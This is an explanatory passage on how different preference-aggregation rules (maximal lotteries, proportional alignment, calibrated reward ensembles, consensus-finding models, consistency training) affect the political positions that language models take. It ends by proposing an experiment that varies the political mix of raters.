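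Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims for the same result. It looks for a model whose answers no other model can beat more than half the time. The proof assumes that raters who have no preference between two answers pick one at random. Both methods need only the share of raters who prefer each answer in a pair, and no information about who the raters are. Adding near-copies of an answer also doesn't help or hurt its side, which avoids a known fault of Bradley-Terry training.

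Their main experiment has the same structure as the five-rater example, with colours in place of political positions. Three simulated people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. From 2,048 simulated comparisons, the researchers trained one copy of Gemma 2 2B with RLHF and another with a form of Nash learning. The RLHF model almost always answered "red", and the Nash model almost always "blue". When the researchers removed green from the options, both models chose blue.

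So the prediction from voting theory holds in a real language model, at least when the model chooses among three one-word answers. Political questions allow far more possible answers.

Following the majority also makes the raters' politics more important. On the earlier panel of left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters, maximal lotteries would switch from the centre answer to the left one as soon as the left's share passed 50%, while Bradley-Terry training switches at about 56%. A company that adopted the majority rule but kept a panel that was 52% left-wing would move its model left.

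### Giving each view a share of the answers

Other researchers object to choosing a single winner when opinion is divided. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose population-proportional alignment, in which the model gives each answer about as often as raters rank it first. Their method uses only the raters' comparisons and doesn't require data on which group each rater belongs to.

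The method starts from each answer's lowest win rate against any other answer, u. Raters who like an answer best will choose it in every comparison, so their share of the panel can't be larger than u. The model then gives answer i with probability

uᵢ / (sum of u over all the answers)

In the five-rater example, the lowest win rate is 0.6 for answer 1, 0.4 for answer 3 (against answer 1) and 0 for answer 10 (against answer 3). The model therefore gives answer 1 60% of the time and answer 3 40% of the time, the same split as between the two camps of raters. Its average position is 1.8, which no rater holds and the model never outputs.

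The match isn't always exact. Suppose half the raters want a left-wing answer, half want a right-wing one, and everyone ranks a compromise second. Every pair then splits 50/50, so all three answers have the same u and the model gives each a third of the time, including the compromise that nobody ranks first. The comparisons would look the same if a third of the raters ranked each answer first, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell the two panels apart. Kim and colleagues therefore guarantee each group only a fraction of its proportional share, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the u values, or two-thirds in this case.

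Proportional training is harder to manipulate than Bradley-Terry training. A group that makes up a share w of the panel can raise its favourite answer's probability to at most (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. In the five-rater example, neither camp can gain anything this way. The drawback is that the rule can't always choose the Condorcet winner, since that would leave the minority with no share of the probability. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually moves the model from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

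The method was tested on Qwen2.5-3B, first with simulated people's rankings of ten colours and then with groups that preferred different expertise or writing styles. None of the tests involved politics. The main measure was how much of its proportional share the worst-served group received. This was 9% on colours, compared with almost nothing under DPO, and 50% on writing style, compared with 38%. Despite these improvements, some groups remained far from a proportional share.

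### Several reward models instead of one

A set of reward models can represent two camps that rank answers in opposite ways, which a single score can't do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model in the set a weight and requires the weights to match the raters' split on every pair of answers. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, reward models with a total weight of 60% must score it higher.

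Two reward models are enough to fit the five raters' comparisons. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the answers 1, 3, 10, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them 3, 10, 1. Many different sets of reward models usually fit the same comparisons, so a reward model in one of these sets need not correspond to any real group.

The method requires data on how raters split on each pair, but not on who they are. In practice, several people have to rate the same pair, which doesn't happen in most preference datasets. The researchers proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard in general, but that a small set can come close. The number of models needed depends on how much error a developer will accept, not on the number of raters. In their experiments, such sets matched the raters' split more closely than the best possible single reward model.

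Each reward model then trains its own language model, and a developer still has to decide which one answers the user. The paper describes three options: the system could choose a model at random in proportion to the weights, pick the one that suits the user's stated preferences, or present several models' answers, either separately or merged into one. On a political question, the same ratings would produce a proportional mix of opinions, a personalised opinion or a two-sided answer, respectively.

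The next table compares the rules on the five raters, ignoring the reference model. In the last column, the raters can also choose a hedge that they dislike only mildly (h = 1.5).

| Rule | Answers 1, 3 and 10 | With the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training | Answer 3 | Hedge |
| Maximal lotteries | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 60% answer 1, 40% answer 3 | 60% answer 1, 40% hedge |
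| Calibrated reward models, chosen at random by weight | 60% answer 1, 40% answer 3 | 60% answer 1, 40% hedge |

The hedge wins outright only under Bradley-Terry training. Under the two proportional rules, it replaces answer 3, because the raters at 6 now like it best. If companies switched to maximal lotteries and their models still hedged as much, the Borda-like averaging in current training probably wouldn't explain the hedging.

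A developer can also hold the vote when the model answers instead of during training. In Freedman (2026), *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model drafts several answers, and a jury of reward models, each fitted to one rater's comparisons, ranks them. A voting rule then picks the answer that the user sees. Fitting the jury requires a record of which rater made each comparison, but the developer can change the rule without retraining the language model. Freedman compared four rules using five simulated raters with values meant to resemble those of different centuries, and found that both the rule and the make-up of the jury could substantially change the outcome. With these raters, the Borda count would pick a different answer from the one chosen by the other three rules.

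### Models trained to find agreement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write new statements that people who disagree could accept, rather than using a voting rule to choose among existing answers. Participants wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, then rated the model's attempts at a consensus statement. The researchers trained a reward model to predict each participant's rating and used those predictions to rank new statements by their appeal to the whole group.

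This approach removes the hidden context behind the Borda result, because the system knows each person's opinion and the designers choose openly how to combine the members' satisfaction, for instance by maximising the average rating or protecting the least satisfied member. Participants preferred the best model's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presented the Habermas Machine, which added a round in which participants criticised a draft and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. These ratings are evidence that the statements weren't bland, because a statement that avoided the question should not seem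 informative.

An analysis of the statements' wording found that successful ones kept to the majority's position while including points from dissenters, so they weren't neutral between the two sides either. Average ratings can hide an unhappy minority, since a statement that pleases four people out of five will still score well. In the 2022 study, when the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. This suggests that a minority's approval depends on the system taking account of its views, and that people can tell when it hasn't.

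Both systems wrote for small groups whose opinions they had as input. A chatbot usually answers one person without information about what everyone else thinks, so its developer would have to decide in advance whose agreement to aim for.

### Balance without a vote

Consistency training changes how a model handles politics without asking people to rate political answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes the work by Bakker and colleagues as the closest earlier method, but replaces a group's approval with a language model's assessment of balance. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer, then scored the trained model's answers from 1 to 5 by where they fell between the two. Answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward. The model was also rewarded for helpfulness.

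The researchers trained Qwen3 14B on about 500 prompts for each reward. The model's score for treating the two sides with similar tone and framing rose from 21% to 62%, its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%, and its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test from 82% to 98%. GPT-5.5 assigned the first two scores and was not the judge used in training, so those gains did not come only from fitting the training judge's preferences.

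It's unclear whether the model's own policy preferences changed. They became more centrist according to the paper's text, but stayed in the same range as before according to the chart's caption.

The midpoint between two reference answers also isn't the median of any group of people. If the right-leaning reference were more extreme than the left-leaning one, the midpoint would shift to the right. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly. Developers would then again have to decide who should vote and how to count the votes.

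### The missing experiment

In the experiments that clearly moved models' politics, researchers chose the direction themselves by labelling one side's answers as better, adjusting the weights or defining the midpoint. Ali and colleagues used real liberals and conservatives as raters, but measured emotional awareness and toxicity rather than political lean. The results show that rewards can give a model a political lean, but not how much of the lean in current models comes from raters.

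Gaebler and colleagues ran an experiment on gender stereotypes that could serve as a template. Their models recommended one of two jobs to a person, and the researchers switched a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. With ordinary reward models, GPT-OSS made more stereotypical recommendations as that share grew. The effect also spread to film recommendations, which weren't part of the training. The researchers introduced the bias artificially, but their design measures how much a given change in the labels changes the model.

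In a political version, researchers would recruit real raters by party and vary the mix, for example from 30% to 70% on the left. All the raters would compare the same left-wing, right-wing and two-sided answers, written equally well, and the researchers would train the same starting model separately on each panel's ratings. If the model's position shifted with the panel's, that would show that the raters' politics matter. If the model hedged whatever the mix, raters of all parties probably prefer hedged answers or share an idea of what the company wants. If it leaned left even after training on a mostly conservative panel's ratings, the lean would more likely come from the reference model and its training text. Retraining on the same ratings with maximal lotteries, a different voting rule, would then separate the raters' effect from the rule's.

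No published study appears to have done this. Ali and colleagues have released their data and code, so an easier first step would be to recreate the models they trained on liberal and conservative raters' judgments and ask those models about policy. A difference in their answers would be informative, but finding none would prove little, because the raters judged answers about gender and were not asked which political positions they preferred.
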